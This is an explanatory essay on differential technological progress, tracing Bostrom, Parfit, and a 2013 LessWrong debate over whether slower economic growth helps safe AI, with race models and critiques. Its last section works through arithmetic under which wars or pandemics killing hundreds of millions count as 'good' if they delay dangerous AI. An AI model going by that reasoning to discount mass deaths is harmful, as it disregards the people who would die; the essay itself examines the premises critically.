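# Differential technological progress as the only priority, and the conclusion that catastrophes could be good

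## Safer technologies before dangerous ones: the idea from 2002 to 2012

Differential technological progress is the strategy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. For example, vaccines would come before engineered viruses, and a reliable method of making powerful AI safe would come before powerful AI itself. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, proposed the idea in 2002 as "differential technological development", and later writers have used both names.

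Some people who worry about AI have since taken the idea much further. They think present events matter for the long-term future only through their effect on whether protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. If they are right, a recession, a pandemic or even a war could be good if it slowed dangerous AI more than it slowed work on AI safety. This reasoning depends on claims about technology, AI and the moral weight of future generations, and most of its basic parts were in print by 2012.

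### Bostrom's proposal of 2002

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) surveyed the disasters that could permanently end humanity's prospects. The list included nuclear war, engineered disease and a badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than any person) with goals that lead it to destroy its makers. Bostrom's subjective opinion was that it would be a mistake to put the total probability of such a disaster below 25%.

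Bostrom expected bans on dangerous technologies to be only partly effective. When a technology promises large profits, one of the world's many independent powers will probably develop it, especially if the work doesn't require rare materials or a large factory that inspectors could find. A partly effective ban is enough for some hazards. The ozone layer, for example, can survive a few manufacturers still selling chemicals that damage it. But if a weapon can copy itself in the wild, a single violation of the ban could kill everyone.

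He also did not want to halt technology as a whole. He counted the permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential disaster, so if humanity stopped developing for good, that would itself be one, which he called "technological arrest". This conclusion is partly a matter of definition. But a general slowdown also has a practical weakness, because if it delays a weapon and the defence against it by the same amount, the weapon still comes first.

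He thought people could still influence how fast particular technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they appear. So he thought they should try to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

Bostrom's main example was molecular nanotechnology, the prospect of building machines atom by atom. He expected that engineers would one day be able to make bacteria-sized robots that copy themselves and feed on organic matter. Anyone who released a destructive version might wipe out the biosphere. The defence would have to be a kind of immune system for the whole planet, which he judged considerably harder to build than the weapon. If research takes its course, the weapon therefore comes first, and until the defence is ready, survival depends on keeping the weapon out of the wrong hands.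 That would be difficult, because making such robots does not require the rare isotopes or conspicuous facilities that nuclear weapons do. Bostrom wanted the defences deployed before many independent powers have the weapon, since a technology that many people share is extremely hard to contain.

For biology, he recommended that governments and funders promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible. He treated developments as neutral for security if they help attack and defence equally, unless they come from responsible countries and increase those countries' lead over possible enemies.

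Surprisingly, given what came later, he put superintelligence among the technologies to promote. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later in any case, and that if it arrived early it could advise on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology, which would shorten the period of vulnerability. Getting nanotechnology first, he thought, would do little to make superintelligence safer. This argument for accelerating AI lends some support to Nielsen's complaint in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) that it is often hard to say which technologies count as protective.

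### From technologies to knowledge

Ten years later Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave AI a different place in the scheme. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, was a small organisation in Berkeley, California, that studied how to make a future superhuman AI safe. Its best-known researcher was Eliezer Yudkowsky. MIRI published his debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how fast AI might improve as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

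Yudkowsky also founded LessWrong, an online forum about how to reason well. Its members, usually called the rationalist community, overlap with early AI safety research and with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good. The forum and the institute were closely tied. Muehlhauser posted *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’* on LessWrong, inviting readers to comment on his work with Salamon while it was still under peer review.

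The finished chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), reviewed the evidence for three claims. The first is that there is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100. The second is that, if they do, vastly superhuman AI may well follow through a rapid advance called an "intelligence explosion". The third is that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. The practical question was how to make a controlled explosion more likely.

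They thought Bostrom's advice about technologies was too narrow for that purpose. A good outcome would also depend on solving problems in decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose, and in value theory, which studies what is worth wanting. Solutions to these problems are knowledge that few people would call technology. They therefore recommended differential intellectual progress, defined as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress" (quoted in LessWrong's *Differential intellectual progress*). Bostrom's proposal is a special case of this. Applied to AI, the advice is that safety work should outpace capability work, so that people develop safe superhuman AI before they develop superhuman AI of just any kind.

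The Alignment Forum's *Differential intellectual progress* explains why progress in AI as such counts as increasing risk, even though safe AI needs it too. Friendly AI, the term then used for very powerful AI that shares human values, requires both the ability to build such a system and a theory of how to make it friendly, while unfriendly AI requires only the first.

Let *C* be the date at which researchers can build very powerful AI, and *S* the date at which they know how to make it safe. Unfriendly AI becomes possible at *C*, and friendly AI at *C* or *S*, whichever is later. If *S* comes first, even the earliest such system can be made safe. If *C* comes first, there is a dangerous interval of *S* − *C* years during which researchers can build only unfriendly AI. A breakthrough that brings *C* forward by two years lengthens that interval by two years, an advance in safety theory that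 brings *S* forward shortens it, and an event that moves both dates equally leaves it unchanged. This model assumes that researchers could complete the theory of safety separately from capability work, and it leaves out whether anyone would use that theory.

A later post for Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, widened the concept further. It proposed the term "differential progress" for favouring any risk-reducing development over any risk-increasing one, including non-intellectual changes such as the spread of democracy. The post listed economic growth as both possibly risk-reducing and possibly risk-increasing, because people disagree so much about its effects.

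### Why the future carries so much weight

None of this settles how much people should give up to get the order right. Those who answer "almost anything" usually rely on an older argument about extinction. In *Reasons and Persons*, the British moral philosopher Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Counting only deaths, they are right, because the world had nearly five billion people, so the first war would kill well over four billion and the second would kill fewer than fifty million more.

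Parfit held that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is very much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If all of possible human history were a single day, what has happened so far would fill a fraction of a second. The survivors of a war that killed 99% of people could continue that history, but extinction would end it. Parfit expected two groups who agree on little else to accept this view. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, would object to losing the happiness of future people. Those who think the sum of happiness matters little, and who care instead about science, art and progress towards a just world, would object to losing future achievements.

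In an essay left unfinished at his death in 2017, Parfit considered who would deny that extinction is bad. Some pessimists would, because they think most lives contain too much suffering to inflict on anyone new. Some optimists would too, because they hold that an outcome cannot be worse if it is worse for nobody, and people who never exist have lost nothing. Parfit's ranking is also not most people's first reaction. The Psychologist reported an experiment in which Stefan Schubert and colleagues at Oxford put versions of the comparison, with 80% dead in place of 99%, to 1,251 members of the British public. Most did not see extinction as uniquely bad until the researchers led them to reflect on its long-term meaning. The experiment does not settle whether their first answer or their later one is better.

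Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each could support ten billion people, a civilisation that had settled them all would number 10<sup>23</sup>. Assuming a lifetime of a century, each second of delay forgoes more than 10<sup>13</sup> (ten trillion) lives. If future minds could run on computers, his estimate rises to about 10<sup>29</sup> lives per second. Taken alone, these figures seem to imply that a utilitarian should push technology forward as fast as possible.

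Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters far more than avoiding delays in technological development, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. From a utilitarian point of view, he concluded, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

A short calculation reproduces the figure. Suppose that a settled universe would stay usable for *T* years and produce the same value in each of them, and that humanity has a probability *p* of getting there. The expected value is *pT*. If people accept a delay of *d* years to raise that probability by one percentage point, the expected value becomes (*p* + 0.01)(*T* − *d*). The two are equal when *d* = 0.01*T* / (*p* + 0.01), which is at least one hundredth of *T* because a probability cannot exceed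 1. If *T* is a billion years, the break-even delay is at least 10 million years. Ten years is one part in a hundred million of that future, so a decade's delay would break even if it lowered existential risk by about a millionth of a percentage point. The calculation assumes that a delay removes only a small part of one end of a very long future. Economists and philosophers have since examined the value of speed more closely.

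Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for "standard utilitarians", but he did not extend this to everyone. Person-affecting utilitarians, whose duties are mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway, see no loss in lives that never begin. If nobody now alive will live to see the stars settled, they would count extinction as a loss of perhaps 40 years, on average, from each of some six billion lives. Bostrom considered that very important but not completely dominating, in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease. If some living people might survive to enjoy the settled universe, person-affecting utilitarians have a reason to speed up settlement, because people who die of old age before then will miss it. He added that mixed moral views could support either conclusion.

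### Two kinds of catastrophe

The argument uses a distinction between existential and global catastrophes. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that an existential catastrophe would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A global catastrophe may kill very many people, but humanity can recover from it. He called risks of this sort "endurable", and his examples included severe global recessions, a world war fought with conventional weapons, and a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade. He also wrote that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential disaster, though it would be terrible for the cities under attack.

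Bostrom said that by "endurable" he did not mean acceptable. Yet in the same paper he described the world wars, the great epidemics and AIDS as "mere ripples" from the standpoint of humanity as a whole, because they had not determined the long-term fate of the species. On the lower estimate in *Astronomical Waste*, ten trillion potential lives are lost for each second of delay, so the six billion people alive in 2003 equal the number lost in less than a thousandth of a second. Bostrom did not make this comparison, but it follows from his numbers. A utilitarian who accepts them will still treat every death in a pandemic as a loss, but those deaths will count for almost nothing compared with any increase or decrease the pandemic causes in the chance of an existential catastrophe.

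Which of the two kinds a catastrophe belongs to is a question of fact, and often a hard one. Parfit's comparison works only if the surviving 1% can rebuild. If they cannot, the war that kills 99% also destroys most of humanity's potential, and is therefore an existential catastrophe. Bostrom listed nuclear war among the possible causes of extinction partly because civilisation might collapse even if some people survived, and he did not know how well a population living in Stone Age conditions would survive.

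### Important, or the only thing that matters

Bostrom proposed a rule for action that he called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He offered it only as a rule of thumb because, he said, there are clearly other moral aims. He ended his section on differential technological development by recommending peace and international cooperation, which he considered good in almost every scenario. But he also thought that if a state refused to regulate nanotechnology that could destroy the biosphere, and persuasion had failed, other states might have to attack it first, using no more force than necessary and perhaps compensating its people afterwards.

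Someone can think the order in which technologies arrive is extremely important and still weigh it against other things. The Convergence Analysis post explicitly allowed for this. Slowing a technology that carries only a minute risk and would greatly improve the lives of people now alive could count as differential progress and still be bad. Giving out bednets to prevent infant deaths can be good whatever it does to the risks humanity faces.

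The single-priority view is the stronger claim that events matter only through their effect on whether safety arrives before danger. Differential technological development does not by itself imply this view. A person who holds it about AI must also believe that preventing existential catastrophe outweighs every other aim, that AI accounts for nearly all of the existential risk that anyone can change, and that the order of arrival decides whether AI turns out well. Bostrom defended the first belief in full for standard utilitarians, and thought that some mixed moral views would lead to a similar conclusion. In 2002 he had argued more cautiously that reducing existential risk should arguably be "a dominant consideration" for people who act out of concern for humankind as a whole. His tentative ranking that year of the most likely causes of sudden extinction put both the deliberate misuse of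 nanotechnology and nuclear war above a badly programmed superintelligence.

The two views judge a recession very differently. Someone who thinks the order in which technologies arrive is important would weigh the harm of lost jobs and deeper poverty against whatever extra time the recession gives for safety work. On the single-priority view, job losses and poverty matter only if they change whether safer technologies arrive before dangerous ones.

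## 2013: the argument that slower economic growth helps safe AI

Yudkowsky (2013) tentatively argued that a weak economy might be good news, because slower growth could improve the chances of friendly AI (FAI). He posted the argument, *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, on LessWrong in June 2013, and the 175 comments on it contain most of the early debate about its premises.

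He had grown up believing that economic growth made up a very large part of human well-being, perhaps most of the difference between the Middle Ages and the present. He still considered "growth is good" an excellent first approximation for a world where steady technological progress continues. He departed from it only on the assumption that the long-term future is decided by a race between friendly and unfriendly AI.

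### Why growth would favour dangerous AI

The argument depends on the difference between serial and parallel work. In serial work, each step builds on the one before, so adding people does not speed it up much. An example is a mathematician who needs one theorem before she can state the next. Parallel work can be split into parts that many people do at once, so a company testing ten thousand chemical compounds can finish sooner by hiring more chemists.

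Yudkowsky thought that safety work was the more serial of the two. If humanity failed to build friendly AI, he thought the most likely reason would be the depth of research needed for a theory of stable self-improvement, meaning a way for an AI to rewrite itself repeatedly without losing its original goals. A second possible reason was failure to solve what he called the goal transfer problem, which is how to give the system the right goals in the first place. He expected both problems to require mathematics and insight. By contrast, people could build unfriendly AI by cobbling together many separate pieces, which a large field can produce faster than a small one.

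He also thought that unfriendly AI would gain more from raw computing power. One commenter found this puzzling, since a friendly and an unfriendly system might run on the same methods and differ only in their goals. Another replied that the builders of a friendly system must understand it well enough to know that its goals will last, which probably requires a fairly clean design. A tangle of poorly understood parts might become intelligent if run on enough hardware, but nobody could predict what it would do, and it would almost certainly be unfriendly.

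Economic growth funds more researchers and computers. If these speed up the development of dangerous AI more than the theory of safety, slower growth would delay dangerous AI and leave more years to work on the theory. Yudkowsky wrote that he would prefer a world where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to one where it was due in 2035.

He tried to answer the obvious objections in advance. A richer world would give more money to safety research, but also to the wider AI field, most of which was moving towards unfriendly AI. It would produce more geniuses, but some would work on each side. People might learn sooner how to raise human intelligence, but the same scientific advance would hasten unfriendly AI. He warned that anyone who considers one good effect of growth, and ignores that growth leaves less time before unfriendly AI arrives, can easily produce a spurious argument in its favour.

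### What he did and did not propose

In the post's best-known passage, Yudkowsky wrote that he had sometimes thought, "half-jokingly and half-anthropically", that he should look for investments that would pay off in an endless slump. He had in mind a continued Great Stagnation, the slow growth of rich countries since the 1970s, and an indefinite Great Recession in which the whole developed world ended up like Spain. He reasoned that such scenarios would make up most of the surviving "Everett branches", the parallel worlds of one interpretation of quantum mechanics. If growth leads to unfriendly AI, the people still alive later will mostly live in worlds where growth was poor. Some commenters took this reasoning to absurd conclusions.

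He was asking whether a good person should take or avoid the chances that come along to help the economy grow. He did not recommend causing a slump. In a note he added to the post, he wrote that deliberately slowing the world economy would probably have very small effects and that many ways of trying would be risky. When a commenter raised the broader dangers and benefits of growth, he repeated that diverting resources from safety research to slowing growth seemed "risky and ineffectual".

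He faced this choice himself, on a small scale. He had considered collecting his ideas for raising a country's growth in a post, such as replacing its cars with a fleet of self-driving electric ones. He thought the chance that anyone would carry them out because of him was tiny, but he was somewhat reluctant to promote ideas that would leave everyone worse off if they succeeded.

Yudkowsky also preferred other targets to economic growth. He told one reader that moving resources out of AI research would slow unfriendly AI without making the world poorer. Another asked about a world where computing power grew by only 4 or 5% a year, like the economy, instead of doubling every couple of years. Yudkowsky thought this world would have a much better chance of survival, because its programmers would have to rely on better algorithms and weaker machines. He had been relieved to learn that individual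 processors were no longer getting faster at their old rate, and was far more confident that this was good news than that the Great Recession was.

One commenter, Kawoomba, observed that AI research is such a small part of the world economy that almost any other influence can outweigh the effect of growth on it. A cold war between the United States and China, for example, would slow growth but speed up research with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed with the general point.

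### The race as a small model

The argument depends on whether *S*, the date when researchers know how to make very powerful AI safe, comes before *C*, the date when they can build it. Suppose that safety requires 40 years of serial work and that dangerous AI is 30 years away. *C* then comes ten years before *S*. Now suppose that a long slump cuts AI research to two-thirds of its former speed. Dangerous AI then takes 45 years, and if safety researchers keep working at their old pace, they finish in 40 years, five years before it arrives.

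But if the slump also cuts safety work to two-thirds of its speed, safety work takes 60 years and dangerous AI takes 45. Dangerous AI still arrives first, and the gap grows from ten years to fifteen. A commenter called mwengler made the same objection to Yudkowsky, arguing that slower growth only delays the outcome if it doesn't change the proportions of the two kinds of work.

In general, if the slump leaves AI research at a fraction *a* of its old speed and safety work at a fraction *b*, the finishing times become *C*/*a* and *S*/*b*. Safety work finishes first when *b*/*a* is greater than *S*/*C*. In the example, *S*/*C* is four-thirds and *a* is two-thirds, so *b* has to be more than eight-ninths. A slump that slows dangerous AI by a third therefore doesn't prevent disaster if it slows safety work by a ninth or more.

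The claim about serial work is meant to keep *b* close to 1. If the pace of safety research depends on a handful of people thinking in sequence, more money would not have sped up their work much, and they need not slow down much with less, provided they can keep working at all.

### Wei Dai's version

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, had also assumed that slower growth was good for friendly AI, but his reason did not depend on serial work. He supposed that unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and that the world does 10 units of work a year on unfriendly AI and 1 on friendly AI. With no economic growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If growth of 5% a year raises both kinds of work by 5% a year, unfriendly AI arrives in about 35 years.

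Whether the economy stands still or grows, researchers do a tenth as much safety work as capability work, so they have completed only 100 of the 2,000 units of safety work when unfriendly AI arrives. But Dai's slow world has more calendar time in which something might change that ratio.

Suppose safety work starts to grow at its own rate, for instance because more people come to take the danger seriously. It would have to grow by a little under 5% a year to complete 2,000 units in the stagnant world's 100 years, and by about 17% a year in the growing world. Yudkowsky added that the most likely source of such a change was the rationalist and effective altruist movement, which was growing faster than the economy.

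The commenter owencb considered this the strongest single argument that growth might currently be bad, but he pointed out that a weak economy might also slow the movement, because people need time and money to join or fund it. He guessed that the movement's growth would respond less than one for one to economic growth, though he did not know how to measure this. If he was right, a slump still helps in Dai's model, but by less than the calculation above suggests.

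Dai became less sure as he read the discussion, and wrote that he had not thought enough about the question. He also doubted Yudkowsky's account of the work. He thought giving an AI the right values was probably harder than keeping them stable, because it was more a philosophical problem than a technical one, and the world has much less untapped philosophical talent than technical talent. He added that the first friendly AI might not need a full theory of self-improvement, because it could design a successor, pass on its values, and repeat this only a few times. Yudkowsky said the debate had made him question the conclusion too, but not yet reject it.

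### Christiano's list of requirements

Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student in computer science and later a leading AI safety researcher, made the most detailed criticism. He broke the argument into five claims, said he could not see how anyone could defend a probability above one half for any of them, and put the chance that all five were true below 1%. Yudkowsky responded to the claims one at a time. His odds are for versus against each claim, so 5 to 1 means a probability of five-sixths.

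| Claim that Christiano thought the argument needs | Yudkowsky's answer |
|---|---|
| Whether AI is friendly or unfriendly matters more than anything else for future welfare | 5 to 1 or 10 to 1 in favour |
| AI will come quite soon, and relevant work has already begun | Not needed: even 80 years would not be a comfortable amount of time |
| The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of how an AI can keep its goals stable | 2 to 1 up to 4 to 1 in favour, taken together with the next claim |
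| The main difficulty of that theory, compared with work on unfriendly AI, is its serial depth | See the previous claim |
| A 1% rise in economic activity this year has a noticeable effect on how parallel AI work is | 10 to 1 or better, if the claim about future welfare is true |

Yudkowsky thought Christiano had committed an "unpacking fallacy". Anyone can make an event look improbable by describing one route to it as a long series of necessary steps, giving each step a modest probability and multiplying the probabilities. He said he could do this to the moon landing. Some of the listed steps would turn out to be unnecessary, and the list would leave out other ways the event could happen.

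Muehlhauser asked another forum member, Chris Hallquist, to look for research on the subject. Hallquist found experiments in which people thought a death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" was more probable than a death from natural causes, although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Doctors at Stanford made a similar mistake. But these experiments concern lists of alternatives, and even the closest one he found did not test the error Yudkowsky had described.

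The complaint about unpacking explains only part of the disagreement. Five claims at one half each have a joint probability of about 3%. Yudkowsky wanted to remove the claim about timing and merge the two about theory. That would leave three claims, whose joint probability at one half each is still only about 12%. His own odds multiply to between a half and three-quarters. Most of the gap between his figure and Christiano's therefore comes from how likely each man thought the individual claims were, and neither had much evidence.

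Christiano denied that he had made a mistake. He replied that many events that did happen were unlikely beforehand, as every winning lottery number was. He had put a low probability on one specific chain of causes, and the alternative was every other way the future might go. He also thought that parallel work is not harmful under most models of how people will solve the important problems in AI. Nobody would say, he argued, that putting more engineers on a dam makes them less likely to understand it before it is built, on the grounds that one of them might stumble on a crude way to build it.

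### How much growth does besides

Christiano thought the effect would be tiny even if the argument were correct. He guessed that a sustained 1% increase in productivity might make the future 0.1% worse if all five claims held, or 0.002% worse for each year of the increase. Multiplying that yearly figure by a 1% chance that the claims hold gives 0.00002%. He expected growth to do several orders of magnitude more good by lowering the risk of war.

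Yudkowsky was asking about the effect's direction, not its size. An effect of two parts in ten million can still determine whether growth is good or bad for the long-term future if every other effect is smaller or cancels out. Christiano conceded that such a small effect could dominate "if there was literally nothing else going on". So they had to compare it with growth's other effects.

Christiano argued that speeding up everything equally would change nothing, but that growth speeds up some things more than others. It speeds up most of what people are deliberately trying to do, including education, science and better government. It does not speed up ageing or natural disasters, and it speeds up wars and accidents less than proportionally. By the time it reaches any given level of technology, a faster-growing world will therefore have gone through fewer wars and will have better-educated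 people making decisions. He concluded that if most people are trying to do good things, growth should be good on balance. He set out a fuller case in an essay the following year.

Yudkowsky asked how any of this would help researchers finish the theory of friendly AI in time. He argued that if better education and safer politics arrive together with faster computers, people reach the dangerous point sooner and with less serial thought completed. He asked for a concrete scenario. Christiano was reluctant, because he did not think detailed stories were a good way to reason about the future, but he offered a few. In one, someone deciding whether to switch on an AI of doubtful safety correctly waits. In another, someone argues that one line of research is safer than another, and the listeners can tell that the argument is sound. He thought people trying to win a war or prevent a social collapse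 would be more likely to take the risk.

Part of the disagreement was an older one about how AI will develop. Yudkowsky expected a "local foom", in which one AI project improves its own system so fast that it leaves the rest of the world behind. He also debated this with Hanson. On that view, the outcome depends on whether one team has the right theory on one particular day, and the state of society has little influence. Christiano gave a fast local foom a fairly small probability. If many people and institutions will shape AI over a long period, peace and competent government matter a great deal.

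Yudkowsky suggested a fairer way to put the question, since comparing the present world with a poorer one brings in all the other harm that poverty does. He asked people to imagine that the progress made from 1913 to 2013 had taken ten fewer years, so that the world had its 2013 economy and technology in 2003, and to consider whether it would then be better or worse prepared for AI. This comparison is much less lopsided because neither world is poorer when it reaches the dangerous technology. The slower world has had ten more years to think, but also ten more years in which a war or an epidemic could have happened.

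### Does growth make research more parallel?

Katja Grace, a researcher who later led AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, granted every other premise but objected to the claim that growth leads to more parallel work. If output rises and the population does not, each person gets more done in a working life, so one person can do in sequence what would have taken several people. The number of AI researchers at any moment need not change much, but each will in effect have worked for longer before somebody new has to start from scratch. For example, a self-driving car, or even a better lid for a coffee cup, leaves a researcher more of the day for research.

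If safety work goes worse when it is split among many people, growth should help it. Grace thought growth seems like speeding up time only to people who imagine everyone else working faster and forget that they would too.

Yudkowsky doubted that Christiano would agree with her, but Christiano did. He distinguished two senses of "parallel", the number of people working on AI at the same time and the share of the whole project that each person completes. Growth has little effect on the first but increases the second. For growth to harm safety research in the way Yudkowsky described, that research would have to be several times more sensitive to the first than to the second.

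Grace's point is strongest where productivity gains give researchers more time and better tools, and weaker where growth pays for more people and machines, because an AI company with rising revenue can hire a thousand engineers in a year. Her reply also does not answer the claim that unfriendly AI benefits more from computing power, and it does not affect Dai's version, which did not mention serial work.

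Other readers questioned whether safety research is especially serial. Vaniver suspected that people tend to see their own work as serial and other people's as easy to divide. As a test, he proposed asking whether you would rather have two copies of yourself working for six months or one working for a year, and then asking the same about somebody in another field. In a comment under *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, owencb pointed out that institutions such as peer review already let mathematicians divide up work that looks naturally serial. He also expected a prosperous society to put proportionally more people into work with no short-term pay-off, which describes AI safety better than AI itself. He thought that most of the safety research done before powerful AI arrives would come from people who had not yet joined the field. If so, the field's growth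 rate matters more than the number of years its present members have left.

### Serial work when AI does part of the research

In May 2020 a LessWrong user who had seen Yudkowsky make this claim several times asked, in *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, where to find an article explaining it. The answer pointed to the 2013 post and to a podcast interview in which Christiano appears to reject the claim.

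Nate Soares of MIRI later made the argument more definite. In his simplified model, safety needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be done in five-year pieces, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people are available. If powerful AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Anything that brings it two years closer leaves the safety research a year short. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* recounts that he gave Einstein's general theory of relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry as examples of such work. Each seems to have needed one researcher to retreat and think for years. The same post invited readers to look for ways to divide this kind of work.

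Soares's figures are illustrative, and his examples show that some theoretical work has been serial, but not that AI safety depends on work of that kind. Much current safety research consists of experiments that many teams can run at once on existing AI systems.

AI systems now do part of the research, so the pace of serial work no longer depends only on how fast people think, as it did in 2013. A thousand copies of an AI researcher would help only with parallel work, but one that thinks ten times faster than a person would also shorten the serial part. In the example with 40 years of safety work and 30 years of capability work, suppose that AI researchers this fast arrive after 25 years. The remaining 15 years of safety work then take a year and a half. If AI also speeds up the remaining five years of capability work tenfold, dangerous AI arrives after 25 and a half years, a year before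 the safety work is done. If it doesn't, dangerous AI arrives after 30 years, three and a half years after the safety work is done.

The result therefore depends on which kind of research AI speeds up first, the subject of *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (alignment research is the part of safety work that tries to give AI the intended goals). In the post's hopeful scenario, AI can contribute to many areas of research by 2030, and it solves key problems in the theory of alignment and in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. Capability research gains little from the extra labour because it depends mostly on ever more computing power. By the time AI can speed up capability research too, in 2032, the main safety problems have already been solved. Yudkowsky had counted computing power as an advantage for dangerous AI in 2013, but in this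 scenario the need for it holds dangerous AI back.

One participant in the discussion of this forecast went further and suggested that AI could take over safety research sooner than capability research, because safety research tends to consist of shorter tasks. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that safety needs decades of connected thought. Another participant thought that the length of a task matters less than whether anyone can check the result. Capability researchers can usually measure whether a new model performs better, but it is much harder to establish whether a model behaves well because it has the right goals or for some other reason. Using AI to produce safety research quickly does not remove that difficulty. Those who expect the central problem to require a wholly new approach also doubt that rapid progress on today's smaller problems will help solve it.

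## How the reasoning reaches the conclusion that a catastrophe could be good

Yudkowsky asked about slow economic growth, but his reasoning applies to anything that delays dangerous AI more than it delays safety work. If a long recession helps for that reason, then a pandemic or a war with the same effect helps too. On the single-priority view, the argument has five steps:

1. The long-term future is so large that its value outweighs everything else.
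2. Whether humanity reaches a good future depends on whether safety arrives before dangerous AI.
3. Events therefore matter only through their effect on that order of arrival.
4. Some disasters from which humanity would recover would delay dangerous AI more than they delayed safety work.
5. Those disasters would therefore be good.

### Which premises are moral and which are factual

The claim that the future outweighs everything else is mainly a moral one. It depends on the fact that a very large future is possible, but also on the moral judgements that a life that may never begin counts as much as the life of someone now alive, and that it is right to add all these lives together.

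The claims that a good future depends on the order in which technologies arrive and that a disaster could help are both factual, but the second holds only under strict conditions. In the race model for 2013, a slump that slowed AI research by a third helped only if safety research kept more than eight-ninths of its speed.

The other two steps are inferences, and both need premises that aren't in the list. Events matter only through their effect on the order in which technologies arrive if a disaster can't affect the long-term future in any other way. But a war might leave the survivors unable to rebuild, or living under a government that makes every later decision worse. Those effects also matter to anyone who cares about the long-term future.

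In the last step, "good" means only that the world with the disaster is better, all things considered, than the world without it. It doesn't follow that anyone should cause a disaster. That conclusion also requires believing that people should do whatever has the best expected results, even if it means killing, and that an attempt to cause the right sort of disaster would work as planned.

### Why the deaths almost vanish

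Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, as Parfit expected, and a billion people live on it at any one time, each for a century. About 10<sup>16</sup> people (ten thousand trillion) would then live in the future. This number is small by Bostrom's standards, because nobody leaves the planet.

Let *V* be the number of future lives, *D* the number of people a disaster kills, and *x* the change it makes in humanity's chance of reaching that future. The expected effect, counted in lives, is *xV* − *D*, so the calculation counts the disaster as good when *x* is greater than *D*/*V*. If *V* is 10<sup>16</sup>, a war that killed 500 million people would count as good if it raised the chance of a long future by more than one in twenty million, or 0.000005 percentage points.

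Nobody can estimate a war's effect on AI nearly that precisely, so in practice the deaths never determine whether the calculation favours the war. Suppose someone thinks that a war would change humanity's chances by one percentage point but does not know in which direction. One percentage point is worth 100 trillion lives, so the calculation favours the war if she is just 50.00025% confident that the change is an improvement.

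Changing the inputs makes little difference to the conclusion. If the disaster kills four billion people, the break-even point rises to 0.00004 percentage points. If it kills 500 million but a future life counts for only a thousandth of a present one, the break-even point is 0.005 percentage points, which is still far too small to detect. If people settle the Virgo Supercluster for a billion years, as in Bostrom's larger estimate, there are 10<sup>30</sup> future lives and the break-even point is a hundred trillion times lower than if they stay on Earth.

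The argument that a catastrophe could be good works even with a fairly low estimate of the danger from AI. One LessWrong commenter, who put the chance of doom nearer 5% than 50%, thought the difference no longer mattered much for policy, which is right on the figures used here. If the risk is 5% and a disaster removes a thousandth of it, humanity's chances improve by 0.005 percentage points, a thousand times the improvement needed to offset half a billion deaths.

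The deaths carry real weight only if the moral premise changes. One could decline to count people who may never exist, limit how much the future counts, or hold that no total benefit can justify certain harms.

The same arithmetic can count heavily against a disaster. A war that lowered humanity's chances by one percentage point would mean 100 trillion fewer expected lives, and its direct death toll would again be negligible by comparison. Whether the view counts a disaster as good or bad therefore depends on whether *x* is positive or negative.

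### When civilisation recovers badly or not at all

The calculation so far assumes that humanity recovers fully. In a blog post by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2015), the author was less sure. The author believed that every known global risk, with the possible exception of advanced AI, is much more likely to cause a catastrophe short of extinction than to kill everyone. After such a catastrophe, the author thought recovery was significantly more likely than not, but saw some "highly uncertain" probability that civilisation would never fully recover.

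Some LessWrong members had tried to quantify this four years earlier, in comments on a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011). One of them thought that nuclear war was very unlikely to cause immediate extinction, but that it could damage civilisation too badly for it ever to reach a "positive singularity", meaning a good outcome from superhuman AI. An unstable society might also take fewer precautions with new technology. This member subjectively estimated a 0.1% to 1% chance that nuclear war would prevent a good outcome.

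Another member pointed out that the estimate is the product of three probabilities: that a war happens, that it rules out a good outcome, and that a good outcome would otherwise have come. If the chance of war is 20% and the chance of a good outcome is 25%, the original estimate implies a 2% to 20% chance that a war would rule out a good outcome that was otherwise coming. The same member thought there was a substantial probability that nuclear war would lower existential risk on net.

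The first member agreed but said this would not change the estimate much. If a war is twice as likely to do harm as to do an equal amount of good, the expected harm is still a third of the original figure.

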